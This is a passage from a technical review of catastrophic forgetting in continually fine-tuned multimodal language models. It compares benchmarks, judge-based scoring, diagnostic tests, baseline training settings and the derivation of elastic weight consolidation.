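|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 82.45 | 21.26 | 93 | 92 | 82 |
| TextVQA | 49.99 | 28.74 | 83 | 75 | 74 |
| ImageNet | 96.05 | 10.25 | 69 | 97 | 55 |
| GQA | 56.40 | 36.78 | 64 | 72 | 56 |
| VizWiz | 55.45 | 32.45 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Locating objects | 31.27 | 0.83 | 35 | 58 | 52 |
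| VQAv2 | 62.20 | 42.50 | 64 | 75 | 58 |
| OCR-VQA | 57.08 | 57.08 | 66 | 78 | 78 |

Backward transfer is −32.62 by exact match and −10.88 by the judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that LLaVA mainly lost the ability to follow instructions and kept most of its knowledge. The ScienceQA results fit this well, with a drop of 61 points by exact match and 10 by the judge. On ImageNet, the score dropped 42 points even by the lenient judge, which is hard to square with their conclusion.

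The judge's scores also had much less room to fall, since the base model already did far better with the judge than by exact match, so it is more informative to compare each score with the base model's. The judge's average was 65 for the base model, 74 when each task was scored just after its own stage, and 63 at the end. Exact match ended at 28.7, about four times the base model's 7.12. By these two measures, most of what LLaVA retained from the eight stages was the form of the answers.

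Increasing LLaVA from 7 billion to 13 billion weights improved backward transfer to −28.79 when scored by exact match, but it stayed at −11.00 when scored by the judge. The larger model kept the answer formats better but lost as much content as the smaller one.

### How far to trust the judge

Chen and colleagues checked the judge by having GPT-4 and a group of AI researchers grade LLaVA's replies with the same instructions. The averages agree fairly well, but the results for single tasks do not:

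| Change from just learned to end | Qwen1.5-32B | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (BWT) | −10.88 | −11.50 | −8.13 |
| ImageNet | −42 | −31 | −13 |
| VizWiz | +5 | −17 | −4 |
| Locating objects | −6 | −1 | −8 |

On ImageNet, human graders found a modest loss, but the judge found a very large one. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much credit a nearly correct answer should get. When LLaVA called a pickup "Car", the judge gave it 8 out of 10, although the ImageNet task is meant to test whether a model can tell such classes apart.

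The judge is least reliable on locating objects. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA on the tasks in alphabetical order, exact match on this task fell from 37.73 to 0.00 while the judge's score rose from 75 to 94. MiniGPT-v2 never produced a box that passed the exact test, yet the judge gave it 91 after training on this task and 94 after the last task. The judge, Qwen1.5-32B, processes only text, so it cannot check a box against the picture. The small drop in LLaVA's scores from 58 to 52 is therefore poor evidence that the model could still locate the objects.

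Bounding boxes need a different check. A program can test whether the reply contains four coordinates and, if it does, record their overlap with the correct box instead of a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5. In one case in *SEFE*, the overlap was 0.49, which exact match scores the same as a reply with no box.

*SEFE* documents two more weaknesses of the same judge. It often gave high marks to a bare "Yes", even when that had nothing to do with the question. And if a model answers a multiple-choice question with a box, a judge can't infer from the reply what the model knows. *SEFE* therefore relies mainly on exact match and uses the judge's scores as a supplement. Those scores can help to explain a drop in exact match, but a team should have people read a sample of the replies before it draws conclusions about a single task.

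### Superficial and essential forgetting

*SEFE* distinguishes superficial forgetting, in which a model's replies no longer have the form that an old task requires, from essential forgetting, in which the form is right but the content is wrong. For example, after the stage on locating objects, LLaVA-1.5 answered a GQA question with a bounding box. After the ImageNet stage, it answered "Maillot", an ImageNet class, to a TextVQA question that called for a number. A reply in the wrong form may also hide a loss of knowledge, so *SEFE* tries to remove the format errors first and then measures what is still missing.

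Its explanation for the format errors is that each stage trains the model on a single style of answer. The remedy, Answer Style Diversification, rewrites part of each task's training data into other styles. There are five in all:

- yes or no
- multiple choice
- a word or phrase
- an answer with an explanation of about 20 words
- an answer with an explanation of about 50 words

Another multimodal model, InternVL2-26B, does most of the rewriting. To make a yes-or-no question, it appends a proposed answer to the original question and asks whether that answer is correct. Half of the proposed answers are right, and the model generates plausible wrong answers for the other half. By default, 80% of the examples keep their original style and each of the other four styles gets 5%. The number of examples stays the same, so any gain comes from the variety, not extra data.

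The ablation on CoIN adds this remedy to plain LoRA tuning, and then adds RegLoRA, *SEFE*'s penalty on changes to important weights:

| Training | Just-learned average | Final average | Running average | BWT | Final average by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 70.21 | 41.59 | 39.53 | −28.62 | 61.75 |
| With varied answer styles | 68.13 | 47.88 | 59.71 | −20.26 | 69.59 |
| With varied styles and RegLoRA | 69.02 | 58.57 | 63.04 | −10.45 | 73.29 |

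Varied styles removed a little under a third of the forgetting measured by exact match. The running average rose by 20 points and the final average by 6, so this helps most if people use the model between stages. Rewriting 10% of the data gave a final average of 46.93, nearly as good as rewriting 20%, and rewriting 80% was no better, at 46.85. The quality of the rewriting hardly mattered either, since using a smaller version of InternVL2 with 8 billion weights to rewrite the data gave a final average of 48.72.

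The scores for single tasks show where format was the problem. ScienceQA ended at 54.05 with plain LoRA and 74.45 with varied styles, and VizWiz rose from 20.80 to 50.45. ImageNet did not recover (41.25 against 39.30) until RegLoRA brought it to 83.10, which suggests that most of its loss was essential. Varied styles also lowered the score on OCR-VQA, the last task, from 64.30 to 47.80. No later stage could have caused forgetting there, so the model must have learned the task less well.

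However, varying the answer styles does not isolate the effect of format. If it changed only the form of the replies, scores from a judge that ignores form should not have improved, yet their final average rose by almost 8 points. *SEFE* suggests two possible reasons. Severe format errors can keep even the judge from recognizing knowledge, and tasks with similar answer styles may need smaller weight updates, which would overwrite less. The method also requires retraining on the whole sequence.

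Counting malformed replies takes much less work, because a program can check whether a reply is one of the option letters, a set of coordinates or a label from the class list. Accuracy on the well-formed replies then gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge the model retains. The estimate may be too high, because the questions that still get well-formed replies may be the easier ones.

### Ignoring the question

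A model can answer in the right format and still be wrong for reasons other than lost knowledge. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to classify ImageNet photographs by choosing from four class names. They then varied the type of question and the type of image separately. Every training and test prompt asked for a single letter, so differences in answer format cannot explain the results.

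Accuracy changed little when the images were unfamiliar. It rose from 86.80% to 87.87% on classification questions about other collections of images, such as flowers and cars, and fell from 61.82% to 60.31% on new types of question about new types of image. It fell much more, from about 53% to 43%, on ImageWikiQA, which uses ImageNet images but asks for facts about the object, such as where an animal lives. This happened even though Li and colleagues had used a low learning rate that prevented forgetting elsewhere.

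They suspected that the model had learned to name the object in any ImageNet picture, whatever the question. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the correct class name. A question about an animal's habitat would then include the animal's name as an option, which correctly describes the picture but does not answer the question.

| Model | Original options | Class name added as a wrong option |
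|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 53.25% | 42.05% |
| After tuning on ImageNet | 42.95% | 5.55% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and a model that had simply lost the facts would drift towards that figure. A score of 5.55% therefore means that the tuned model was systematically choosing the class name. The first row is a necessary control because the base model also sometimes chose the class name, which lowered its score by 11 points. Without that row, a reader might attribute the whole effect to tuning.

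Li and colleagues conclude that the tuned model ignores the prompt and has not lost its knowledge. The class-name test supports the first claim more strongly than the second. The tuned model was also 10 points worse on the original questions, which did not offer the class name as an option, and missing knowledge could explain some of that loss. Their remedy, mixing general instruction data into the training, considerably improved accuracy on ImageWikiQA, as one would expect if the main problem was a narrow habit.

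The same test can be adapted to a longer sequence of tasks. For each old multiple-choice task, the team replaces a wrong option with the kind of answer that the latest stage rewarded, then tests the models from before and after that stage. After an ImageNet stage, for example, one wrong option in a ScienceQA question could be the name of the object in its picture. When a task has free-text answers, the habit may show in the replies, as when the MNIST-tuned LLaVA called an airplane "8".

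### Scoring the reasoning apart from the answer

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, testers can check that reasoning directly for missing knowledge. In MLLM-CTBench, Guo and colleagues trained models to reason this way and had another model score the reasoning from 0 to 100 on logical coherence, faithfulness to the image and knowledge of the subject. They averaged the three scores, leaving out the image score for text-only tasks.

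Most of this work used a purpose-built evaluator, a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained on 2,100 pairs of responses labelled with GPT-4's preferences. On 630 responses that people had also rated, its rank correlation with the human scores was between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on which model had written the responses and how that model had been trained. The correlation for a larger general-purpose judge varied more, from 0.67 to 0.80. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.85 to 0.88.

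After plain sequential fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a backward transfer of −6.43 on answers and −3.74 on reasoning. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning survives better than final answers. Their LLaVA-1.5 results can't be used for a similar comparison, because most of the reasoning scores listed for that run duplicate answer scores from a Qwen run.

Their results for models trained with defences are mixed. When they trained LLaVA-1.5 with a penalty on weight changes (EWC), backward transfer was −11.08 on the answers and −5.52 on the reasoning. With a penalty on output changes (LwF), it was −8.61 on the answers and −11.28 on the reasoning. Answers are measured by accuracy and reasoning by a rubric score, which are different units, so a gap of two or three points between them means little.

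Guo and colleagues then used regression to find which part of the reasoning best explained the drop in correct answers. Loss of subject knowledge had the largest standardised coefficient, 1.87, but another of the three scores had a coefficient of 1.74. Coefficients this large usually arise when the explanatory variables are strongly correlated, which is likely here because one evaluator gave all three scores to the same text. If so, the regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

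This result may not contradict CoIN, where format explained most of the loss, because the regression did not include answer format as a variable and so could not have attributed any forgetting to it. The tasks also differ, since CoIN's stages alternate between letters, words and boxes, while MLLM-CTBench draws on specialised subjects such as medicine, economics and art. A team therefore can't assume that either explanation applies to its own sequence.

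### Right answers that rest on different evidence

All of these tests start from wrong answers, but a model can also keep answering an old question correctly while relying less on the picture and more on which answer the wording makes likely. It will then fail when a picture shows something unusual, and the score matrix will not show this in advance.

Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, tested for this by removing one source of evidence at a time and leaving the rest of the input unchanged:

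| Source of evidence | How they suppressed it |
|---|---|
| Image | Mask regions of the picture, or remove some of its feature vectors |
| Question | Mask the content words but keep the formatting |
| Text recognised in the image | Delete the words, or replace them with a placeholder |
| Chart or table | Mask axis labels, legends, cell values or plotted elements |

In their pilot study, they measured how much the loss on the correct answer rose when each source was missing. A large rise means the model depended heavily on that source. Each source's share is its rise divided by the sum of all the rises.

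Suppose masking a chart raises the loss by 1.5 and masking the question raises it by 0.5. The chart then accounts for 75% of the total rise and the question for 25%. Two stages later, the rises are 0.3 and 0.9, so the chart's share is 25% and the question's is 75%. If the model answered correctly both times, its accuracy has not changed, but it now relies mainly on the question instead of the chart.

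The pilot compared plain LoRA with LoRA plus distillation, a form of output penalty, over a sequence of eight stages. Distillation reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.72% to 1.57%. With distillation, however, accuracy had barely fallen while the use of evidence had changed a lot in 66.3% of the comparisons between an old task's original model and a later one, compared with 14.4% for plain LoRA. This doesn't mean that plain LoRA preserves the use of evidence better, because a comparison counts as hidden forgetting only if accuracy has held up. A method that loses more accuracy therefore has fewer comparisons that can qualify.

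The main experiments tested more methods on a sequence of tasks involving visual questions, documents, charts and tables. Their measure also includes how much the output probabilities shift when a source is missing.

| Method | Final average | Average forgetting | Correct answers whose main evidence changed | Hidden forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC (weight penalty) | 51.96 | 16.06 | 36.7% | 54.0% |
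| LwF (output penalty) | 50.88 | 16.45 | 36.1% | 52.9% |
| O-LoRA | 54.30 | 12.60 | 33.9% | 46.7% |
| Continual LLaVA | 56.53 | 9.86 | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| *SEFE* | 59.41 | 8.10 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Their own method, which penalises changes in evidence use | 64.06 | 4.22 | 14.8% | 12.9% |

Even with *SEFE*, the main source of evidence changed for almost a quarter of the answers that stayed correct. The largest changes were on documents, charts and recognised text, where models relied less on the evidence in the input and more on what was likely in general.

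Ranking methods by hidden forgetting gives almost the same order as ranking them by ordinary forgetting, so this test adds little to the score matrix for someone who only wants to choose between methods. It is useful for finding the tasks on which a model that seems stable has stopped using the image.

The rates also depend on the thresholds chosen for a small drop in accuracy and a large change in evidence. A masked picture is an unusual input, and the loss may rise partly for that reason. The test also uses the earlier model as its standard, and that model may not have relied on the right evidence. If it had been guessing from the question and later training taught it to use the chart, the test would count the improvement as forgetting.

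### Whether the connector or the adapters forgot

A team that has established a real loss can find out which part of the model caused it by restoring parts one at a time. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Projector Forgets Too* ("projector" is their word for the connector). They tuned LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-Chat-7B on the six UCIT tasks in sequence and saved the connector and the LoRA adapter after each task. They then tested each old task with the connector saved after that task and the final adapter, and again with the adapter saved after that task and the final connector.

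For LLaVA-1.5, the average scores over the six tasks were:

| Adapter | Connector | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Final | Final | 60.86 |
| Each task's own | Final | 73.99 |
| Each task's own | Each task's own | 77.66 |

Most of the loss was in the adapters. Restoring each task's own adapter recovered about 13 of the 17 lost points, and restoring its own connector as well recovered almost 4 more. Restoring only the adapter left a visible gap on VizWiz captions and IconQA. On CLEVR-Math, restoring only the connector recovered more than restoring only the adapter.

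The order of restoration affects how much each part seems to contribute. Gao and colleagues' method, JoMe, includes a step that blends the saved connectors according to how closely the new image resembles each task's images. With the final adapter still in place, this step alone raised the average from 60.86 to 68.71. This gain of about 8 points is twice what the connector added after the adapters had been restored. The connector and adapter were trained together, so repairing one can make up for some of the damage in the other, and their separate contributions don't add up to the total. On InternVL, blending the connectors gained only 2.3 points.

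Gao and colleagues also compared the connector's outputs for the same pictures before and after the later stages. For the earliest tasks, their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) had fallen to 0.83 by the end. The language model's internal features drifted in every layer, most for the earliest tasks. Only the restoration test measures how much accuracy was lost because of these changes. A team that keeps the connector frozen can skip this test, because the connector does not change.

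### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests should come first, particularly those that can rule out an explanation before a more expensive test depends on it.

1. During training, save the replies, the adapter and the connector after every stage. Without them, most of the later comparisons would require training the sequence again. Run each test on the base model too where possible, as its scores on the judge and the class-name test were far from what one might have assumed.
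2. Count the malformed replies for every old task whose score fell. This uses replies that already exist and takes almost no computation. If most of the lost answers are malformed, retrain with varied answer styles before trying anything more complicated.
3. Grade the remaining wrong answers with a judge, except for boxes, which need the overlap measure. Have people grade a sample from each task, because the judge and the human graders disagreed by 29 points on the size of the ImageNet drop.
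4. Add a tempting wrong option to the multiple-choice tasks. If the model from after the latest stage picks it much more often than the earlier model did, the training data needs more variety of questions. Errors that remain after steps 2 to 4 are the best candidates for lost knowledge, and the weight, output and projection defences are meant for those.
5. Restore the adapter and the connector separately for the tasks with real losses. Restoring both simply reproduces the score from just after the task's own stage, which is already in the matrix. With six tasks, this means ten extra test runs, and the result shows whether a defence has to cover the connector.
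6. Suppress the sources of evidence on tasks whose scores held up, starting with charts, documents and any task where a wrong answer would be costly. With three sources, each question needs four passes through the earlier model and four through the current one. If the main source has changed, test the model on pictures that contradict the likely answer before relying on its score.

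## Getting the plain baseline right: learning rate, low-rank updates and mixed data

Researchers judge a defence by how much it improves on plain sequential fine-tuning, so a poorly trained baseline makes every defence look better than it is. For example, on the same five domains and with the same base model, O-LoRA finished 20 points above plain LoRA in the results of Zhao and colleagues (48.28 against 28.49), but only 2.5 points above it when Guo and colleagues ran both for MCITlib (55.54 against 53.00). Plain LoRA's score rose by almost 25 points between the two papers, while O-LoRA's rose by 7.

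### Seven ways to learn one task

Li and colleagues also used their ImageNet task to measure how much the training settings matter for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Training took one pass of about 80,000 steps, and CLIP supplied wrong options that resembled the right one. The tests cover four combinations of questions and images:

| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (which class is this?) | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | flowers, cars, other object collections |
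| Unfamiliar questions | ImageWikiQA (facts about ImageNet objects) | MMMU and VMCBench (broad multiple-choice tests) |

The experiments varied which part of the model was trained, whether all of that part's weights were updated or LoRA was used, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. A learning rate of 1e-5 means 0.00001. Before tuning, the model scored 80.11% on ImageNet.

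| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Change on familiar questions, unfamiliar images | Change on unfamiliar questions and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | 1e-5 | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model, all weights | 1e-6 | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model, LoRA | 1e-4 | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Image encoder | 1e-5 | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
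| Image encoder | 1e-6 | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
| Connector | 1e-5 | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Connector | 1e-6 | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

Li and colleagues seem to have mislabeled the fourth column as unfamiliar questions about familiar images. The gain of 1.06 matches their separate figures for familiar questions about unfamiliar images. On unfamiliar questions about familiar images, the same recipe lost 10.40 points.

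The first two rows differ only in the learning rate. The higher rate gained 0.19 points on ImageNet but lost 32 more points on the general tests. Someone who tried only 1e-5 would conclude that the model badly needed a defence against forgetting. Learning less can't explain why the model forgot less at the lower rate, since the ImageNet scores are nearly equal. That explanation holds only for the connector, which learned almost 5 points less at the lower rate.

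The two-weight example can't reproduce this result. While the model trains on task B, its output on task A is always 1 + w1, so the same progress on B changes A's output by the same amount at any learning rate. w1 falls below 0.1 after 11 steps at a rate of 0.1 and after 114 steps at 0.01, and A's output is then about 1.1 in both cases. The benefit in a real model must therefore come from something the example lacks. One possibility is that a lower rate reduces weight changes that the new task does not need. In the example, w2 has a gradient of exactly zero and doesn't move. In a model with billions of weights, most gradients are small and noisy, and AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, can move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step even when its gradient is tiny. Over 80,000 steps at a high rate, weights can drift a long way.

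The base model already classified most ImageNet images correctly, so Li and colleagues also tested the 1e-6 recipe on two rare kinds of image. On microscope pictures of blood cells, accuracy rose from 18.15% to 84.34%, while the general score, measured on unfamiliar questions and images, fell from 61.82% to 61.19%. On frames from pituitary surgery, accuracy rose from 25.61% to 51.33%, and the general score ended at 61.56%. The recipe also worked on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL, with no loss in the general score. On the older LLaVA-1.5, the general score fell 3.72 points, from 41.45% to 37.73%.

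Forgetting also depends on how many layers are trained. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, found that it becomes severe as tuning extends from the last layers of the language model to earlier ones. They note that earlier studies of defences had tuned only the last 12 layers of LLaVA, or fewer than five. A baseline from such a study would show much less forgetting than one that updates the whole language model.

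### Mixing in general instruction data

A low learning rate and LoRA both failed on ImageWikiQA. Much of the drop in performance there came from the model's habit of naming the object, as the class-name test showed. To address this, Li and colleagues replaced part of the ImageNet data with other material, keeping the number of training steps the same.

They first replaced half of the examples with data from each of three sources in turn. Flowers102 helped only slightly, probably because it is another classification task. OCR-VQA, which requires the model to read text, helped more, and the 665,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning helped most. They then varied the share of this last source from 0% to 70%. Accuracy on ImageWikiQA improved markedly up to a share of 50%, where ImageNet accuracy was still within about a point of the unmixed run. Going to 70% brought no further gain.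 OCR-VQA helped even though its book covers look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so the variety of questions seems to matter more than the images.

The two-weight model shows how data from a different task can protect an old one. Suppose a general example has input (1, 2) and target 3, which the starting weights (1, 1) already satisfy. Training on this example and task B together ends at (0, 1.5), the only point that solves both. Because the general example pushes w2 up, A's output there is 1.5, halfway between its value of 1 after training on B alone and the correct 2.

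Training on the LLaVA mixture can count as a baseline or a defence, depending on the model. The mixture is just public data for Qwen2.5-VL, but for LLaVA-1.5 it replays the model's own instruction tuning and includes examples from several of the datasets used to test forgetting. In a fair comparison, the plain run and the defended run both use the same mixture.

### Five domains without stored examples

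Li and colleagues next trained LLaVA-1.5 on the five domains that Zhao and colleagues had assembled, in the same order and without general data, using two plain methods. The first updates all the weights at a learning rate of 1e-6. The second trains a new LoRA pair for each task and adds its product to the weights at the end of the stage, so the original weights W0 become W0 + A1B1 after the first task and W0 + A1B1 + … + A5B5 after the fifth. The final model is no larger than the original and needs no method for choosing an adapter.

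These are the scores after the last stage:

| Method | Remote sensing | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 | 34.85 |
| Plain LoRA | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 | 28.49 |
| O-LoRA | 62.68 | 35.17 | 16.93 | 34.44 | 92.16 | 48.28 |
| L2P (learned prompts) | 63.82 | 34.63 | 22.96 | 38.58 | 92.98 | 50.59 |
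| Merged LoRA | 77.20 | 58.97 | 51.43 | 47.44 | 90.24 | 65.06 |
| Full tuning at 1e-6 | 79.10 | 61.22 | 52.36 | 50.52 | 91.29 | 66.90 |

(Li and colleagues print 67.44 as the average for full tuning, but the five scores average 66.90.)

Both plain methods beat every specialised method in Zhao and colleagues' replay-free comparison by at least 14 points. Merged LoRA scored 77.59 on remote sensing right after training on it and 77.20 four stages later, so it forgot almost nothing of that task. Their own method, MR-LoRA, reached 67.31, but it keeps a separate adapter for each domain and stores 20 examples per task to train a router that picks the adapter.

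The comparison is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from Zhao and colleagues' paper. The MCITlib runs provide a tougher comparison. In those runs, the best replay-free method, a longer-trained version of ModalPrompt, reached 61.78 and DISCO reached 60.33, both still below merged LoRA. Most later work has not adopted the stronger baseline. In *AWARe*, Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026) froze the parts of the model that respond most strongly to a set of sample inputs and trained the rest. Their average of 62.10 is 9 points above the plain LoRA score they took from MCITlib, but 3 points below merged LoRA.

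### Three scores for plain LoRA on driving questions

The driving column contains the widest disagreement. A LoRA-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with no special protection ends the sequence at 0.79 in one paper, 25.43 in another and 51.43 in a third. The published settings are:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, MCITlib | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score at the end | 0.79 | 25.43 | 51.43 |
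| Final average | 28.49 | 53.00 | 65.06 |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 2e-5 | 8e-5 |
| Passes over the data, by stage | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 32 | 8 |
| Adapter | one for all tasks | one for all tasks | new for each task, then merged |

Zhao and colleagues list their settings for MR-LoRA and probably used them for the plain baseline too. If they did, the number of passes can't explain the gap, because every run used the same number. A lower learning rate can't explain it either, because the run with the highest rate forgot least. The remaining possible explanations are the rank, the handling of the adapter and details the papers don't report.

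The score matrix for the first run shows poor learning as well as forgetting. The driving score fell from 51.81 after its own stage to 3.13 after science and 0.79 after finance. The science score was only 25.62 straight after its own stage, 10 points below the untuned model. In MCITlib, by contrast, plain LoRA averaged 64.98 across tasks, measured just after training on each one, almost the same as separate copies tuned on one task each (65.29). Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor learning to starting each stage from the weights left by earlier tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because both of Li and colleagues' methods also start from those weights, and they finished at 47.44 and 50.52 on science.

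Continuing to train the same pair of matrices may be the harmful part. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, one step of gradient descent at rate η changes the update AB by about

−η (G BᵀB + AAᵀ G)

One of the two matrices in a fresh adapter is zero, so one of these terms vanishes. After the adapter has learned three tasks, both matrices are larger and the same learning rate moves the weights further. The terms also tend to grow with the rank, unless the scaling factor in the LoRA code offsets this. This explanation would fit the order of the three scores, but none of the papers tests it. Limited adapter capacity is a less likely cause, because five merged updates of rank 8 have a combined rank of at most 40, well below 128.

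The 0.79 probably reflects, in part, a loss of answer format. The driving test counts a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is often a sentence such as "Two trailers are parked." The final stage, finance, trains only on option letters and yes-or-no answers. Zhao and colleagues observed that plain LoRA overfitted to the last task and gave option letters to questions that had no options. The figures for plain LoRA with 20 stored examples per task are also uncertain, since driving ends at 7.09 in the main results and 22.91 in the appendix of the same paper.

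Later papers reuse such baselines. *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mohta, Ak and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 methods on the five domains in one table. Its plain LoRA row matches MCITlib's, and its L2P row matches Zhao and colleagues'. As a result, L2P appears 2 points worse than plain LoRA, although it was 22 points better in the paper that ran both. The ceiling also differs, with separate copies averaging 65.29 in MCITlib and 69.8 in this table.

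A team can avoid most of this by running the plain baseline both with one adapter trained through all the tasks and with a new adapter trained and merged for each task, at two or three learning rates each. It should save checkpoints within each stage, as Li and colleagues did, and compare retention between runs at equal accuracy on the new task. In a real deployment, the later tasks don't exist when the team picks a learning rate, so it has to choose using the first two or three. The team should then run the same search for the defence and credit it only with its lead over the best plain run.

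### Whether the danger is overstated

Li and colleagues conclude that the threat of catastrophic forgetting "has been overstated". In MCITlib, Guo and colleagues had earlier made the milder observation that forgetting was less severe than in traditional experiments, where a classifier learns new classes in batches. They based this on plain LoRA, which finished 29.56 points above the untuned model on UCIT and 18.15 points above it on the five domains.

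The main evidence on the other side is the backward transfer of −32.62 on CoIN, which Li and colleagues did not run. CoIN's stages switch between option letters, single words and box coordinates, and a lower learning rate would not obviously prevent a model from picking up the latest format. Likewise, in their own ImageWikiQA result, the low rate did not stop the model from learning a narrow habit. Better training might still reduce the losses on CoIN. It might also reduce them on UCIT, where MCITlib's plain LoRA run had a backward transfer of −18.78 at a learning rate of 2e-4, ten times the rate for the five domains.

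The five domains are also easy to tell apart, which makes the sequence easier. *Is Our Benchmark Enough?* (2026) shows that a model's features separate the five tasks so clearly that comparing an input with each task's typical features, with no training, picks the right adapter as well as MR-LoRA's router does. It also criticises the single fixed task order, because the conclusions then depend on that order. Tasks that differ this much may interfere less than, for example, two kinds of chart question with different answer conventions.

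Li and colleagues tested the final model only on the five domains. They ran general tests only in the single-task experiments, and those tests were all multiple-choice. The sequence experiment therefore did not measure the kind of damage to open-ended replies that LLaVA-c found with LLaVA Bench.

The base model, LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023. Newer models seem to forget less under the same treatment. Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-CBench*, an earlier version of MLLM-CTBench, report that stronger base models resist forgetting better. But newer models are not safe with ordinary settings. Liao and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the medical task alone and then ran general tests, with these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

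| Test | Before | After plain tuning on medicine | After AWARe on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical task | 0.357 | 0.521 | 0.477 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 0.740 | 0.040 | 0.730 |
| VStarBench (fine visual detail) | 0.620 | 0.010 | 0.650 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 0.947 | 0.599 | 0.913 |

Li and colleagues fully tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B on PathVQA, the dataset behind that medical task, for 80,000 steps. Its score fell from 75.20% to 74.20% on VMCBench and from 48.44% to 45.00% on the validation questions of MMMU. The two experiments used different tests and model sizes, but those differences hardly explain a drop from 0.74 to 0.04. The learning rate might explain it, since Liao and colleagues list 2e-5 for the language model in their own method, 20 times the rate Li and colleagues recommend. Another of their baselines looks poorly tuned. After full tuning on image captions, LLaVA-1.5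 scored zero or nearly zero on four older tasks, and it scored lower on the captions than it did with LoRA (95.59 against 110.27).

Mohta and colleagues found a similar loss when they tuned InternVL2-8B on captions, image-text reasoning, hateful memes and film genres in turn, using a learning rate of 1e-5 and three passes per task. Its score fell from 72.6 to 48.5 on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, and from 89.7 to 74.3 on DocVQA. Single LoRA adapters for the same tasks left the ChartQA score between 71.5 and 72.4. This agrees with Li and colleagues' table, in which 1e-5 was the damaging rate for full tuning and LoRA caused only mild forgetting.

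A lower rate may not be enough for every new skill. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) taught Qwen2.5-VL models to count, solve jigsaws or read analogue clocks. Ordinary supervised tuning gained 52.9 points on the new task on average and lost 16.6 across eight earlier benchmarks. ReDraft, which revises answers using a reference, gained 56.9 and lost 1.5. Ordinary tuning lost less (7.8 points) when the new task was jigsaws or clocks, which the base models could hardly do, so counting must have caused most of the damage. The comparison covers only one new task at a time.

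Few tests so far use longer sequences. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) trained models that can both interpret and generate images on seven question-answering and captioning tasks in turn. BAGEL, the most stable of them, had a backward transfer of −4.7 points. Chameleon's score on the general test MMBench fell from 37.63 to 20.70 after a captioning stage, then rose to 63.36 by the end of the sequence. When later stages reverse a loss without any old data, the model is more likely to have changed its answering habits than to have lost knowledge. Image generation was far more fragile, and learning a short series of new visual concepts could destroy it completely.

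Replacing supervised tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from a reward, does not eliminate forgetting either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), the newer Qwen3-VL-4B solved sample problems in navigation, mathematics and medical imaging right after learning each task, but failed the same problems after a final stage of training on finance. In *MLLM-CBench*, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised tuning only when training also penalised drift in the model's output probabilities, and caused more without that penalty.

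## Penalising changes to important weights: elastic weight consolidation and its relatives

Better training settings reduce forgetting, but the loss in each stage still contains no information about the old tasks. A weight penalty adds that information. While the old data is still available, the team estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, and the loss in later stages penalises changes to the weights that matter. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) derived from Bayes' rule in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

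### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Write θ for the trainable weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of an old task A and a new task B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights in the light of both datasets:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the ordinary loss on B. The last term does not depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains everything that A's data contributes. It is the log of the posterior after A, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights once A's data is known. If we knew this posterior exactly, we could train on B alone, subtract the log posterior from the loss, and reach the same result as joint training on both tasks.

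The exact function is out of reach for a neural network, so EWC approximates it around θ*, the weights at the end of A's stage. The loss on A is at a minimum there and has no slope, which leaves a quadratic as the leading term:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of g gᵀ over old inputs x and answers y drawn from the model's own output distribution, where g is the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) at θ*. Near a minimum, F equals the second derivative of the loss, but computing it requires only first derivatives. F has no negative curvature, so moving away from θ* never lowers the penalty.

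For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which is one number Fᵢ per weight, and minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

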